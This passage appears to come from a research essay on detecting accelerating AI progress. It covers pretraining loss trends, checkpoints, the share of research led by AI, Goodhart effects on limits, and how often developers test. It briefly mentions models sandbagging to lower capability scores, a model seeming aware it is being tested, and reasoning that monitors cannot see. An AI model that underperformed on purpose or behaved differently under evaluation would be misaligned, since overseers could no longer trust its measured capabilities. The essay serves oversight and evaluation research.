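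The break in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A slow period like this inflates the slope ratio, as it does for Anthropic's index.

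Anthropic's losses again show how much the result depends on which models are included. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, it was 0.237 for the best released model and 0.225 for the best unreleased one, so the fall since April was almost twice as large with the unreleased model included. With that model, loss fell 2.1 times as fast after April as before. The ratio drops to about 1.7 if we date Mythos Preview from its internal use, six weeks before the announcement.

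#### Why losses are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, though both companies would still have to use the same text.

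Changes in training data can distort comparisons of loss even between models from one company. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the progress in pretraining may therefore come from changes in data, which distort loss. For example, a model trained on more code would probably improve more on OpenAI's sample than on text in general.

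### Checkpoints saved during training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves partway through training. Developers can save and test checkpoints every day, but they finish a pretrained model only a few times a year. Outsiders almost never see the leading companies' checkpoints.

Total loss can hide a sudden gain in one skill because it averages over all the text. If a share $w_k$ of the tokens depends on skill $k$, and the loss on those tokens is $L_k$, then

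$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k.$$

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular hacking skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 1 within a week. Total loss falls by 0.002, which is as small as the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A developer can find the change by tracking the loss on those tokens separately.

A separate test can also show progress before the model gives any right answers. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the correct answer to a question is 1%, 4%, 12% and 35% at four successive checkpoints, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 30%. If the model always picks its most likely answer, it is wrong at the first three checkpoints and right at the fourth. But the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rises by a similar amount from each checkpoint to the next.

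#### Early work on predicting sudden gains

Researchers have shown that measures of this kind can work. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better language models predicted words late in a passage than words near its start. This advantage grew abruptly early in training, just as the models developed internal mechanisms for continuing patterns they had already seen. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that suddenly learned to do a kind of addition on examples it had not seen. Measurements inside the network showed the mechanism forming gradually, well before the jump. But the researchers designed those measurements after working out how the finished network did the addition, which an evaluator watching for an unknown ability can't do.

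Fine-tuning is a more practical method. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues took small models that scored no better than chance on a task and trained them briefly on it. This extra training made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers varied the amount of extra training and extrapolated to none, which in some cases let them predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

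At a ninefold gain per year, the rate in Anthropic's policy example, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, or just under four months if the rate of progress has doubled. That is useful warning, but the tests covered four ordinary benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded. The method's success on those benchmarks is weaker evidence that it would predict a dangerous ability no model has yet shown.

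In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on models' internal mechanisms, including ways to detect sudden transitions during training and find their precursors. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures.

Using checkpoints as a warning has its own problems. Neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same network, so a hundred daily tests provide far less information than tests of a hundred separately trained models. Scores can also rise late in pretraining because the developer reduces the size of each training update, and an analyst could mistake this for a new trend. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add abilities that no pretraining checkpoint has, so the developer needs to test checkpoints from that stage too. A checkpoint fine-tuned to reveal skill with biological weapons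 is also a dangerous model itself, which the developer has to protect.

If a test catches a real gain, the warning comes while training is still under way. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months, so a gain detected halfway through pretraining would leave about two months before pretraining ends, plus the time spent on reinforcement learning.

### How much of the research AI leads

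Measures of the research process could show an acceleration sooner than benchmark scores because they track a possible cause of it rather than its results. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A company can produce such estimates monthly or even weekly.

Spotting such a rise early would be valuable for the automated-research threshold, because models that lead more research now may speed up the development of later models. But two points can't determine the shape of the trend. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to be leading the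 company's research by mid-2027.

The share of projects that Claude leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. Suppose people still lead 74 projects, and Claude leads another 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 26%, but useful progress has hardly changed. If people led every project, Claude's share would be zero, even if AI did most of the coding and made the whole company faster. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to produce the estimate, so switching to a new rating model could change the trend. Rating a fixed sample of old projects with both models would reveal that error.

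Staff surveys are an alternative, but they are less reliable than they look. METR (2026) objected to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions and how coarse they were. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Direct tests can provide an outside check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's David Owen reports that early evidence from a test called InnovationEval suggests it can't. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because a model can lead some projects under supervision without being able to replace the researchers.

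### When a measure becomes a limit

Kaplan's second objection to a limit on loss is that a measure can stop being informative once it restricts a company, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A developer could report a worse loss without making the finished model less capable, by changing how it ends pretraining, adding a second training objective, or measuring loss on text whose format suits the model badly. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the developer would have little to lose by reporting a worse one.

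A developer would find it harder to arrange a low score on a general index than a high loss, because it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could discover. An index is therefore a better basis for a limit than loss, though models could still lower the score by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

Even a developer that reports honestly may respond to a limit on pretraining by changing its behaviour. Kaplan's third objection is that such a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was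 being tested. He also accepts part of OpenAI's concern that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so people can monitor less of it.

A measure can also become outdated without anyone gaming it, as thresholds for training compute show. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations to define a frontier model. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer that improves its methods can stay below such a threshold while its models become much more capable.

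Measures of the research process, such as the share of projects led by AI, would be easy to game because someone has to decide what "led by AI" means. If a limit applied at 50%, a company could assign a nominal human leader to each project. The reported trend would then flatten near the limit, and a detector would register a slowdown that had not happened.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two companies differ mainly on how much weight to give loss. Several measures are harder to game than one, but if any one of them is enough to stop development, false alarms become more frequent. Requiring two to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a developer to avoid the limit by suppressing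 just one.

### How often developers have to test

More frequent data shorten the delay only if someone is required to analyse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes safety frameworks as guidelines that developers set for themselves, including how and when they will assess their models. Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and the two reports whose sections on automated research METR reviewed came out in February and August. If a change is equally likely at any time, testing every six months adds an average of three months before anyone can see it, compared with about two weeks for monthly testing.

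Some earlier frameworks tied tests to progress as well as to dates. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which includes gains in efficiency, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. If the rate of progress doubles, tests tied to these increases come twice as often. Tests on fixed dates don't speed up, but they still happen if the developer underestimates its own progress.

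Outside evaluators have also moved away from testing only at release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies and could test unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it first. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so at that pace a team could repeat it only about four times a year.
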